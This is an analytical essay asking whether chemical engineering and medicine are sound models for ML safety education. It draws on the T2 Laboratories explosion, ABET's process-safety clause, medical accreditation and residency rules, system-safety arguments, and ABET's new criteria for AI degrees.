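# Why chemical engineering and medicine may be poor models for machine learning safety education

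## How safety teaching became compulsory in chemical engineering and medicine

Machine learning (ML) safety is the study and practice of keeping ML systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or unintended goals. Practitioners, the people who build, train, adapt or deploy these systems at work, can spend their whole careers without studying it. People who want to change that often point to chemical engineering and medicine, where students now learn safety as an ordinary part of their professional training.

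A common objection to using chemical engineering and medicine as models for ML safety education is that those fields relied on institutions that ML lacks. Both the comparison and the objection depend on how the two professions came to require safety teaching. The requirements are more recent than one might suppose, and they are less consistent in medicine than in chemical engineering.

### What a profession can require

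A profession can control who does its work and what they have learned in several easily confused ways. Licensure is permission from a public authority that a person must have to practise legally. A protected title is a job title that only qualified people may lawfully use, though others may sometimes do the same work. Accreditation is an outside body's approval of a degree programme, based on published criteria. Certification attests to a person's skill, but the law does not require it for practice. One example is the Certified Professional in Patient Safety credential, the subject of JOM's *Incorporating the Certified Professional in Patient Safety credential into undergraduate medical curriculum* (2025).

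These arrangements get much of their force from being linked, most clearly for American doctors. Before a state medical board will grant a licence, a student must earn an MD at a school accredited by the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which comes in stages, and complete at least part of a residency, the supervised clinical training that follows the degree. The licence gives the right to practise and to use the title of physician. Specialty certification comes later and is legally optional, though many hospitals expect it.

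LCME accreditation is formally voluntary, and the LCME describes it that way in its published standards, *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2010). In practice, schools have little choice, because graduates of an unaccredited school would have no ordinary path to a licence. Whatever the accreditor or the examiners require will therefore reach nearly every new doctor with an American MD.

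### The T2 explosion and the chemical engineering degree

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, owned by a chemical engineer and a chemist. By 2007 its main business was a gasoline additive that it made in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. On 19 December of that year, during the 175th batch, the reactor's cooling failed. The reaction gave off heat faster than the heat could escape, and the rising temperature sped the reaction up. At 1:33 p.m. the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including the chemical engineer who co-owned the company.

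The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, reported in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that 32 people were injured. Four were T2 employees and 28 were members of the public at surrounding businesses. A more detailed passage lists 27 workers at nearby businesses and a truck driver making a delivery at T2, which would account for the 28. The agency's case page, *T2 Laboratories Inc. Reactive Chemical Explosion*, gives a lower figure of 13 because it counts only people who went to hospital.

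The owners probably did not know that their mixture could do this. In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent, and the intended reaction ran at about 350°F (177°C). When the CSB had the recipe tested in a laboratory, a second and far more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent above 390°F (199°C). The co-owner who was a chemist had run about 110 trial batches in a one-litre reactor, but by his account never above 380°F, so he would not have seen the second reaction. The small reactor had also needed no cooling. Large vessels have much less surface for their volume and lose heat more slowly, which is why a process that is stable in the laboratory can run away at full scale.

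Three of the first ten full-scale batches produced unexpected heat, and T2 responded by adjusting the recipe and continuing production. One of its design consultants had pointed out the need for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies fixed guide words such as "more" or "no" to each part of a design to find dangerous deviations. The investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did one. Little in print would have alerted the owners to this particular danger, apart from a 1960 patent that hinted at the sodium–solvent reaction. But runaway reactions in general were well documented, and a chemical engineer could have known the accepted method of looking for them without knowing anything about this additive.

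The co-owner who died had a chemical engineering degree and had been active on his university's advisory board for the chemical engineering curriculum, so the CSB looked at what such degrees taught. It cited a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments by the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University. Only 11 percent required any process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants) in the core undergraduate curriculum, and another 13 percent offered it as an elective. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) had been supplying process safety teaching materials since 1992, so a lack of materials does not explain the low figure.

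The Board's best-known finding was that most undergraduate curricula did not specifically address reactive hazards, the dangers of chemicals that react violently. The evidence for this is weaker than for the 11 percent figure, because the survey had not asked about reactive hazards and the Board relied on a sample of curricula whose size it did not give. The Board also did not list poor education as a cause of the accident. It judged that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard, and that the contributing causes were a cooling system with no backup and an inadequate relief system. The claim that a better course would have saved four lives is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

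All three of the Board's recommendations nevertheless concerned education. It asked AIChE to tell its student members about an existing safety certificate, and it asked AIChE and ABET, the body that accredits American engineering degrees, to work together to require reactive hazard awareness in the curriculum. Regulation may have looked less promising to the Board, because the federal workplace rule on process safety had not covered the step where the explosion happened, and because it had already asked two federal agencies in 2002 to extend their rules on reactive chemicals, with only partial success.

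The Board cannot issue fines or citations, so the change depended on AIChE and ABET. According to the trade outlet ISHN's *Chemical engineers institute ready to bolster reactive chemical safety education for students*, AIChE officials planned to meet ABET about the recommendation. AIChE then proposed new wording, and ABET approved it in October 2011, just over two years after the recommendation and less than four after the explosion. The new wording went further than the Board had asked, and the following April the CSB (2012) commended AIChE for covering all chemical process hazards, not just reactive ones. How much the new criterion requires of a programme depends on its exact wording.

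### *To Err Is Human* and the training of doctors

In medicine, the push for compulsory safety teaching came from estimates of how many patients medical error killed. Patient safety, the prevention of harm caused by medical care, became a national issue in the United States in December 1999, when the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, released *To Err Is Human* (2000). The report drew on two large studies of hospital records, which found that care had injured patients in 2.9 percent of hospital stays in Colorado and Utah and in 3.7 percent in New York. Error accounted for more than half of those injuries. *To Err Is Human* extrapolated these results to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997 and estimated that medical error killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Sceptics disputed the figures, but even the lower one exceeded annual road deaths.

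Medicine already had licences, examinations and accreditation. The Institute of Medicine committee complained that the public took these as a seal of approval, although safety had received "only limited attention" in licensing and accreditation. It recommended that licensing bodies periodically re-examine doctors and nurses, partly on their knowledge of safety practices, and that professional societies write a patient safety curriculum and encourage its adoption into training and certification requirements. Education was a small part of the committee's plan, which also included a federal centre for patient safety and mandatory reporting of serious harm. The committee put its main hopes in redesigning hospital systems so that one person's mistake would be less likely to hurt anyone.

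Ten years later, medical schools had changed little. The Lucian Leape Institute, a patient safety think tank, brought together medical educators, accreditors, students and patients for two long meetings and published their conclusions as *Unmet Needs* (2010). The group judged that schools taught the technical practice of medicine very well but did not adequately teach other skills that safe care requires, such as analysing why a system fails, working in teams, and coping with one's own mistakes. Many members of this expert panel already worked on patient safety, and they reached their judgment by consensus, not by counting courses.

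In 2010, the LCME's accreditation standards on curriculum content had no separate entry for patient safety, though they covered organ systems, communication, ethics, cultural bias and many other subjects. One standard did refer schools to longer subject lists in the survey forms. By March 2014, Standard 9 in the LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2014) was titled "Teaching, Supervision, Assessment, and Student and Patient Safety". It has the same title in the edition for the current academic year, *Functions and Structure* (2025).

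The LCME's accreditation standards do not explicitly make patient safety a compulsory subject in American medical schools, though schools may well teach it under a wider label such as systems-based practice. In next year's edition, *Functions and Structure* (2026), Standard 9 has "patient safety" in its heading and requires schools to prepare teachers and supervise students so that neither patients nor students come to harm. It does not require schools to teach students how medical errors arise. Standard 7, which sets the required content, includes the appropriate use of artificial intelligence in diagnosis but does not name patient safety. *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2027), the advance text of the edition that takes effect in July 2028, drops the phrase altogether, even from the heading of Standard 9.

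The firmer requirement comes later, in residency. On 10 March 2017, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits residencies, announced revised requirements that it said placed more emphasis on patient safety (ACGME, 2017). They took effect on 1 July. Under these requirements, residencies must formally teach the goals, tools and techniques of patient safety. Residents must take part in real or simulated safety work, such as tracing the causes of an incident, and must learn how to tell patients and families when something has gone wrong.

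Programmes had until 1 July 2019 to introduce the formal teaching before reviewers could cite them for lacking it, according to the ACGME's *Common Program Requirements Section VI Table of Implementation Dates* (2017). Some related duties, such as taking part in a hospital's safety systems and knowing how to report an incident, were enforceable at once because similar rules already existed. Residencies therefore already had some safety duties before 2017, but this enforceable duty to teach safety formally arrived almost twenty years after *To Err Is Human*. The licensing examination now also covers patient safety, which gives students a reason to learn it whatever their school's accreditor requires.

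### The argument against the comparison

With the two histories in view, the case against using these fields as models for ML comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety teaching spread in chemical engineering and medicine through certain institutions, chiefly accreditors and licensing bodies, which could require it.
2. ML lacks those institutions. It has no licence, no protected title and no binding accreditation of its own.
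3. ML has few codified hazards, that is, dangers set down in an agreed list, standard or rule together with accepted ways to manage them.
4. Many ML practitioners never take a relevant degree, so a rule about degrees would not reach them.
5. Therefore the route that made safety teaching compulsory in those fields will not work in ML.

The premises are all empirical claims, but each needs different evidence. Statutes and accreditation criteria can settle most of the second. The third depends on what standards bodies have written and how much specialists agree about the dangers. Workforce surveys can quantify the fourth.

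Only the first premise can be tested against the histories, and they support it only in part. In chemical engineering the order of events fits. Teaching materials were freely offered for nearly two decades, a survey found that few departments required the subject, and then a rule was introduced. Only counts of courses before and after the rule can show whether it changed what departments taught. Medicine fits less well, because having the institutions was evidently not enough to get safety taught. Its accreditors and licensing boards had the power to require safety teaching long before 1999 but made little use of it. Even after a national committee estimated the number of deaths, the residency accreditor took until 2017 to require formal teaching, and the medical school accreditor still doesn't name the subject in its required content.

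The conclusion concerns only one adoption mechanism, the accreditation rule. An adoption mechanism is anything that causes safety content to be taught or learned, so a grant or an employer's demand also counts. Even if all four premises are true, these other mechanisms remain possible.

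## The case against the comparison, and the case for it

One of the fullest arguments against using medicine as a model for artificial intelligence (AI) is about ethics and hardly mentions safety teaching. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and a review had found that many of these closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) found little reassurance in the resemblance, arguing that principles had influenced medicine because of four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

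### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Medicine has a common aim, the health of the patient, and doctors have fiduciary duties, which oblige them to put the patient's interests first. People disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but doctor and patient want roughly the same thing. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company may sell a system to a bank or a police force, and the system may affect people who had no say, while the company's fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Ethical decisions then become a contest between interests. Mittelstadt considered the objection that hospitals have budgets too, and that private firms develop many new therapies, but answered that strict regulation protects patients from these commercial pressures, while no unified regulation does the same for the people AI affects.

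Medicine also has a long history of professional norms, from the Hippocratic Oath to the American Medical Association's code of ethics, first issued in 1847. Some of the largest revisions followed the worst failures, as when Nazi experiments on human beings led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable account of what a good developer does. Mittelstadt thought such an account would be hard to write because large teams build AI systems, no one person fully understands them, and the people who made a design choice may never learn whom it harmed.

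AI development lacks proven methods for turning a principle such as "fairness" into a design decision. Doctors rarely have to reason directly from principles, because they can rely on ethics committees, professional boards, precedents and hospital policies. AI developers have mostly had to interpret principles on their own. Researchers have proposed ways of building values into a design, but they have tested them mostly in universities, and companies can drop these methods when they cost too much.

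The last item on Mittelstadt's list is legal and professional accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The main computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE, can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working. Mittelstadt cited research in which a code of conduct had a discernible effect only where organisations built it into their culture and enforced it. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work and found no evidence that the ACM's code influenced their decisions.

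### From ethical principles to safety teaching

Mittelstadt argued against the belief that agreed principles would make AI ethical. Using the same four differences against safety teaching extends that argument, and the extension needs its own defence.

One difference is the subject matter. "Fairness" has several conflicting meanings that reasonable people can hold, whereas nobody disputes what it means for a reactor to burst. A HAZOP is also already a procedure, so there is much less to translate into practice. Some ML harms are just as clear, such as a train door closing on a passenger, but others, such as discrimination, raise the same disagreements about fairness.

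The outcome also differs, because Mittelstadt asked what makes people behave well at work, whereas a proposal for safety teaching has to begin with what makes universities teach the subject. A lack of sanctions may explain why a developer ignores a code of ethics without explaining why a department leaves a safety lecture out of its course. Anyone extending the argument to teaching therefore has to show how each missing feature would keep safety out of the curriculum.

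Corrêa and colleagues accept part of the case against the comparison. They restate most of Mittelstadt's points and add that developers' training needs drastic change and their profession needs regulation. They also ask on whom a standard could be imposed while the profession is unregulated. But they still look to medicine as a model, and want AI ethics to enter law the way bioethics did. They and Mittelstadt treat some of the differences between the fields as gaps that AI could fill, and Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

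### What safety engineers would carry over

The case for learning from older fields comes mainly from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the branch's pioneers, argued in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024) that software and autonomy bring new causes of accidents that older methods miss. She argued that engineers should therefore focus less on making each component reliable and more on keeping the whole system's behaviour within safe limits.

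Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas shows the difference. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and more violently. A relief valve can make even a thinner tank safer. *Safety*, a chapter of the textbook for Carnegie Mellon University's course on ML in production, uses this example and applies the same reasoning to ML. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes can do just as much harm unless something else in the system catches them.

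Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, took seven of Leveson's lessons and matched each with something that AI developers could borrow.

| Leveson's lesson | What AI developers could borrow |
|---|---|
| Reliable components do not guarantee a safe system | A search for hazards across the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model |
| A chain of events is a poor explanation of an accident | Limits on how people, software and organisations may act, with ways to enforce them |
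| Probabilities may not be the best way to express risk | A "process model" that sets out the system's goals, what it can change, what it can observe, and how it represents the process it controls |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Designs that give operators more than one way to act, time to act in steps, and a chance to undo mistakes |
| Reliable software can still be unsafe | System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding unsafe actions by any person, program or organisation that controls part of a system |
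| Systems drift towards higher risk | Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is bad for safety | A "just culture", with agreed rules for judging risky acts, so that people feel able to report problems |

The lesson about operators is easiest to see in a real accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the driver's role was the probable cause, but also that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about the inattention that automation encourages. A developer trained in system safety would have had reason to expect that inattention and design for it.

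Some of what these researchers want to carry over would not fit into a course. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make perhaps the boldest case for transfer, calling AI systems "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". They draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Three concern organisations that rush, reward growth over caution, or discourage bad news. The others concern underestimated risks, sound components that combine into an unsafe system, and responsibility pushed onto operators and users. Their remedies include giving critics real power to affect decisions and treating small anomalies as warnings. They also caution that nobody can install a safety culture like an operating system. Engineers can learn in a course why Challenger's engineers failed to stop the launch, but they would still need their employer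 to give them the standing to stop one.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is narrower. Its committee of American experts looked only at systems that can cause physical harm, such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and left out chatbots. The report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. The committee would keep the basic routine of safety engineering, in which engineers identify every harm a system could cause, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and change the design until the risk is low enough for society to tolerate.

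That routine is harder to apply to ML. The best image classifier that the National Academies committee cited was wrong 3 percent of the time on a standard test, while a common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The first rate is about 30 million times the second, though the two may not count errors in quite the same way. The committee judged that existing ML methods alone could not close the gap. Designers would have to add other sensors, fault detection and backups around the model.

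The committee therefore proposed a new engineering discipline that would draw on both fields, and it called for graduate courses combining ML design with systems safety, security and human–machine cooperation. Both fields would have to change their habits. At a webinar described in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich said that ML researchers generally focus on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

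Safety specialists also acknowledge limits to what will carry over. The traditional process starts by defining the conditions in which a system will operate, but general-purpose AI has no such defined conditions outside narrow applications, as Dietterich (2025) pointed out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the established way of justifying confidence in a critical system requires a thorough understanding of its components, which they consider infeasible for ML. Dobbe called it naive to expect that developers could apply the seven strategies straightforwardly. The case for transfer is thus strongest for an ML component with a defined job inside a larger machine, and weaker for a general-purpose chatbot.

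Carnegie Mellon already uses methods from safety engineering to teach machine learning. In their lecture *Planning for Mistakes*, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) tell students to treat every ML model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system accordingly. Students learn the opening steps of STPA and draw fault trees, which show the combinations of events that could cause a failure. The slides also cover HAZOP, the technique that T2's consultant had recommended, and add guide words for ML such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed". In group exercises, students look for ways an automated train could trap someone in its doors. The lecturers warn that none of these methods is sure to find every hazard, which is equally true in a chemical plant.

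### When a difference matters

ML differs from medicine and chemical engineering in many ways, but most of the differences don't weaken the comparison. Suppose an older field made safety teaching normal and had some feature that ML lacks. If the field succeeded for other reasons, or if something available in ML could do that feature's job, it doesn't follow that ML will fail.

Fiduciary duty does poorly on this test. Process safety entered the chemical engineering curriculum without it. Most chemical engineers work for firms and have no patients, and the neighbours injured in the T2 explosion had no prior claim on the company's loyalty. Medicine had long had a fiduciary duty, yet its accreditors were slow to require safety teaching.

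Engineers have a duty to protect the public under their professional codes, but it is weaker than a fiduciary duty, and computing has its own codes from the ACM and the IEEE. A defender of the fiduciary argument could better reply that chemical firms have a selfish reason to care about explosions, which destroy their plants and can kill their owners, as at T2. That shared danger might have some of the effect that duty has in medicine. Many ML failures harm strangers and leave the developer unharmed, which is close to Mittelstadt's worry about developers who never see the effects of their choices. If this is right, the important difference is who bears the harm, and fiduciary duty is only one way to make up for it. The two histories cannot confirm this, because they do not show how much the fear of losses influenced what universities taught.

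Medicine has an ancient professional tradition but was still late to teach safety, so a long tradition does not guarantee early safety teaching. The histories of both fields do support Mittelstadt's observation that professions often reform after conspicuous failures. The T2 explosion and the published estimates of deaths from medical error both gave reformers an opportunity.

The lack of proven methods matters more, because a course needs methods to teach. But Mittelstadt meant methods for applying contested ethical principles. Methods for finding hazards, such as STPA, already exist, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines how readily STPA applies to AI systems.

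Accountability includes both sanctions on individuals and requirements for training. Mittelstadt was writing about sanctions, such as the loss of a licence, but no licensing board had any part in the events that led from T2 to the new requirement. An accreditor did, and it acted on degree programmes, before students could do anything wrong. Mittelstadt mentions in passing that software engineering degrees can now be accredited, but accrediting degrees in a neighbouring subject does not set requirements for ML. Of everything on the list, the power to set training requirements is the hardest to dismiss, because it had a visible effect in both fields.

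### How the two precedents differ

Advocates often mention chemical engineering and medicine together, but the two fields support different conclusions. Only chemical engineering provides an example of a single accident leading to a new accreditation requirement within four years. An argument that ML would need licences before it could have safety teaching has to rest on medicine alone, because only there did a licensing examination add its own pressure. Any argument from a duty to the individual client also has to rest on medicine alone.

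Medicine is also a doubtful source of safety methods. Dobbe named healthcare alongside aviation as a field that had absorbed the lessons of system safety, and offered patient safety as an example for AI. But *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) urges hospitals to learn from industries that treat safety as a science, and to start preventing crises instead of reacting to them. If this is right, an ML course should take its hazard analysis from engineering. Medicine would still be worth studying for how it trains people on the job.

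The histories of chemical engineering and medicine both suggest that persuasion and free materials achieved little before an accreditor acted. This does not show that ML needs an accreditor. Both professions already had one, so their histories offer no evidence of how safety teaching might spread in a field without one.

### Content, teaching method and adoption mechanism

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a precedent as a whole. Chemical engineering and medicine could supply ML with content, meaning facts and techniques for students to learn, such as HAZOP; a teaching method, such as having trainee doctors trace the causes of an incident; or an adoption mechanism that gets the subject taught at all, such as ABET's criterion for chemical engineering degrees.

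A difference between the fields can rule out one of these and leave the others intact. ML has no accreditor, which removes a mechanism, but Kaestner and Vasilescu taught HAZOP without one. If ML's hazards are unsettled, that limits the content, though it is a bigger problem for lists of known dangers than for techniques for finding unknown ones. At T2, a general search for runaway reactions might have exposed a danger that hardly appeared in print. A degree requirement does not reach practitioners who never take a relevant degree, but they can learn the same content elsewhere. In April 2026, for instance, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute offered a public webcast introducing STPA for AI systems (SEI, 2026).

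The three are not always easy to separate. Residents can investigate real incidents because they work under supervision in hospitals that record them. A university ML course would need a partner willing to share its failures, or would have to use invented cases such as the train doors. Leveson's definition of system safety also includes the licensing of critical employees. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes that definition in support of a system safety discipline for AI, so it recommends more than a set of techniques. Importing the whole discipline would mean importing some of the institutions too.

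Content and teaching methods also do not spread just because they are good. Few chemical engineering departments required process safety even when AIChE's materials were available. The National Academies committee said graduate courses on safe ML are needed, but in the findings in its summary it did not say who would require universities to offer them.

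## Accreditation rules and what programmes teach under them

The rule that followed the T2 explosion is a single clause in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025). It requires a chemical engineering curriculum to teach students to use chemistry and physics when they design, analyse and control processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". The clause is part of the program criteria, which apply to one discipline only and supplement ABET's general criteria for all programmes.

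The clause leaves a department a lot of freedom, since it sets no number of hours and names no particular hazard or method, not even HAZOP. Under ABET's general criteria, curriculum requirements specify subject areas, not courses, so a department can comply with a dedicated course on process safety or with safety problems spread across its courses on reactors and process control. However, the clause ties hazards to design, analysis and control, which are the core of a chemical engineer's training, so a department could hardly argue that a lecture on professional ethics was enough.

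ABET is revising these criteria, but the clause about hazards seems likely to stay. The revision that it released for comment in October 2025 keeps that wording. It also adds a list of required engineering topics, from thermodynamics to separations, but process safety is not on the list. The revision also expects teachers to have had recent training in how to teach.

Every engineering degree that ABET accredits must produce graduates who can design "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare". A separate ABET commission accredits computing degrees. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) require graduates to make judgments based on legal and ethical principles, and require the curriculum to cover security, privacy and the effects of computing on people and society. Public safety is not among the required outcomes or topics. ABET accredits software engineering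 as engineering, so an accredited software engineering degree must teach students to consider public safety in design, while an accredited computer science degree need not, although graduates of both may write the same code.

### The new criteria for AI degrees

Until recently, ML had no accreditation of its own. In October 2024 ABET gave responsibility for AI and ML degrees to CSAB, the member society that already led its work on computer science and other computing degrees. CSAB had no target date for any criteria at that point. ABET released a draft for public comment on 24 October 2025, and its computing commission approved a revised text in July 2026. ABET's Computing Area Delegation was due to hold the final vote on 6 November 2026, and CSAB (2026) expected it to approve the text. The criteria would then take effect in autumn 2027.

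The claim that ML has no accreditation of its own is therefore becoming outdated. Critics who cite accreditation against the comparison with chemical engineering now have to make narrower claims about what the new criteria contain and how binding they are.

The October 2025 draft required at least 42 semester credit hours of AI coursework, about a third of a typical American bachelor's degree. It listed seven fundamental topics:

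- AI foundations, such as search and knowledge representation
- programming, data structures and algorithms
- data and knowledge engineering
- machine learning, including deep learning
- design and implementation of AI solutions
- AI system architecture and infrastructure
- "Ethics and responsible AI"

Students would also have to take advanced topics, study at least one area where people apply AI, complete a major project and earn nine credit hours in mathematics and statistics.

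CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) gives the text that the commission approved in July. The last topic on the list is now "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Graduates must be able to evaluate AI systems as well as design and implement them, and the topic on architecture now includes MLOps, the work of deploying ML models and keeping them running. The text no longer has a separate project requirement, but ABET's general computing criteria require a project.

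Neither version mentions hazards, safety, risk or failure. A teacher who wanted to cover ML safety could fit attacks on models under "secure", testing for dangerous mistakes under the evaluation requirement, and hazard analysis under "responsible AI". But a department could also satisfy the "responsible AI" requirement with a few classes on fairness and professional codes. The chemical engineering clause is just as vague about how much to teach, but it is clear about the subject.

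The chemical engineering criteria mention hazards in the same sentence as design. The AI criteria list "Design and implementation of AI solutions" and responsible AI as separate topics, which makes it easy to teach them in separate courses. Carnegie Mellon's lecture, in which students design a system around an unreliable model, is closer to the chemical engineering arrangement.

ABET can write more specific requirements for computing when its member societies propose them. An accredited cybersecurity degree must teach students to apply the concepts of risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking. An accredited data science degree must cover how representative a dataset is, as well as data ethics "including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness". The data science criteria are already in force, and they cover some of the ways ML goes wrong more precisely than the AI criteria do.

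CSAB now leads on the program criteria for AI degrees, as AIChE does for chemical engineering. AIChE used that role to get hazards into the chemical engineering degree. Adding a safety clause for AI degrees would require CSAB to propose it and ABET to agree, but no new institution. Since the first version of the AI criteria has already been through its comment period, the realistic opportunity is a later revision.

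CSAB's second proposal would cover more programmes but require less of them. ABET's general criteria already require every accredited computing degree to teach the techniques, skills and tools of computing practice, and the proposal would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence". ABET is due to make a final decision in autumn 2027, after a year of comment. The wording concerns AI as a tool. A programmer who checks AI-written code before releasing it is using AI responsibly, but may know nothing about how a trained model fails. A companion proposal defines professional responsibilities as obligations expressed through established codes of ethics. These codes are a weak foundation, since the ACM's code had no discernible influence on developers' decisions in the experiment.

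### What gives accreditation its force

ABET's criteria apply only to programmes that seek accreditation. *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?* (Blake, 2026), a news report on accreditors that approve one type of degree rather than a whole university, gives two of the main reasons to seek such approval. It can help a programme gain access to federal student aid and other government grants, and in many professions students must graduate from an accredited programme to qualify for a state licence.

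The licensing rule leaves medical schools little choice about accreditation. Students in a computing department that has never applied to ABET face no licensing obstacle, because nobody needs a licence to build an ML system. The department cannot use ABET's logo, however, which the *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* reserves for accredited programmes.

Chemical engineering is the more useful comparison because licensing matters much less there. Chemical engineers employed by companies can often work without a licence, so a department that lost its accreditation would not shut its graduates out of most jobs. If ABET's criteria still shape what these departments teach, the departments must have reasons besides licensing to stay accredited, such as custom, reputation, or the expectations of employers and applicants. AI departments could come to have the same reasons,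 but they do not have them yet, since the first reviews under the AI criteria would take place in the 2027–28 cycle and a well-known university can probably fill its AI degree without ABET's approval.

The politics of accreditation may also make new requirements harder to add. Republican policymakers have complained for years that accreditors are too close to the professions they serve, and that this leads to unnecessary standards and longer, more expensive degrees. A federal rule that takes effect in July 2027 will require accreditors that need federal recognition to prove they are independent of related trade groups, and will bar them from depending on a professional association for money, staff, technology or office space. Blake reports that the accreditors of veterinary and theological schools already plan to separate from their parent associations.

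The rule covers only accreditors that need federal recognition, so it may not affect engineering or computing degrees much. But the chemical engineering precedent depended on a close relationship between a professional society and an accreditor. Critics of such relationships would see a new safety requirement as another burden on students, and its advocates would have to show that it was worth the time.

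Curriculum guidelines have even less force than voluntary accreditation. About once a decade, a task force led by the ACM recommends what a computer science degree should contain. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), gives AI 12 of its 270 core hours, covering basic issues, search, knowledge representation, machine learning, and the applications and social impact of AI. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) found no documented case of a university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. Departments may still borrow parts of them, and critics from liberal arts colleges argue that no single model could suit every department. A safety topic in such guidelines would be advice, much like the teaching materials that AIChE gave away for years before the 2011 rule.

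### Chemical engineering courses before and after the 2011 rule

Accreditation criteria specify what a department has to teach, but only course counts can show whether teaching changed. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) brings together three earlier surveys of chemical engineering departments and adds a new one covering the United States and Canada.

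| Survey year | Departments that replied | Share requiring a process safety course | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% | 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | 42 |

The 2006 figure is almost twice the 11 percent in the CSB's report on T2, although both come from the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center's survey. The two percentages probably use different denominators. Twenty-one departments are 21 percent of the 102 that replied, but just under 12 percent of the 180 that the CSB counted. The two figures for elective courses, 24 and 13 percent, differ in about the same proportion. If so, the CSB in effect counted every department that did not reply as having no course, which probably made courses look somewhat rarer before the rule than they were.

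The share of departments with a required course doubled between 2006 and 2023, and most of the rise came after ABET approved the clause in October 2011. The evidence that the clause caused the rise is weaker than the table suggests. The share rose from 27 to 37 percent between 2012 and 2014 because fewer departments replied, while the number with a required course hardly changed. Departments that care about safety may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. In 2023 the survey committee wrote to colleagues in its members' networks, and 54 percent of those who replied taught process safety themselves.

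Other developments also encouraged departments to teach safety. A textbook suitable for undergraduates appeared in 1990. AIChE's programme of teaching modules, Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE), began in 1992 with 37 member institutions and grew to more than 100. Companies hosted workshops where academics could see a plant and learn how to teach the subject. The T2 explosion may have persuaded some departments before any rule did. No survey compared accredited departments with similar ones outside ABET's reach, which would be the best way to separate the rule's effect from other influences.

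Counting courses also misses much of the teaching the clause requires, since a department can comply without a dedicated course. In the 2023 survey, 46 percent of departments taught process safety only through material spread across other courses, 22 percent only through a required course, and 22 percent through both. The 2006 and 2012 surveys did not cover material in other courses, so it is unknown how much of it existed before the rule.

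Surveys of individual courses fill part of that gap. In 2010, the year before ABET approved the clause, 25 percent of responding departments covered reactivity hazards in their course on reaction kinetics. By 2020, 68 percent of courses on kinetics and reactor design covered them. This is perhaps the best evidence that the reform worked, because the CSB had complained about the lack of teaching on reactive hazards. However, the 2010 survey also found that 74 percent of departments already covered safety and runaway reactions, and a runaway reaction destroyed T2. Some of the apparent increase may come from differences in how the two surveys worded the question.

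Safety, health and environment was a topic in 64 percent of courses on material and energy balances in 2011, but in fewer than half in 2021. Departments may have moved the topic to later years, where it fits better. In 2022, 97 percent of respondents said they covered process safety in the capstone, the large design project that completes the degree.

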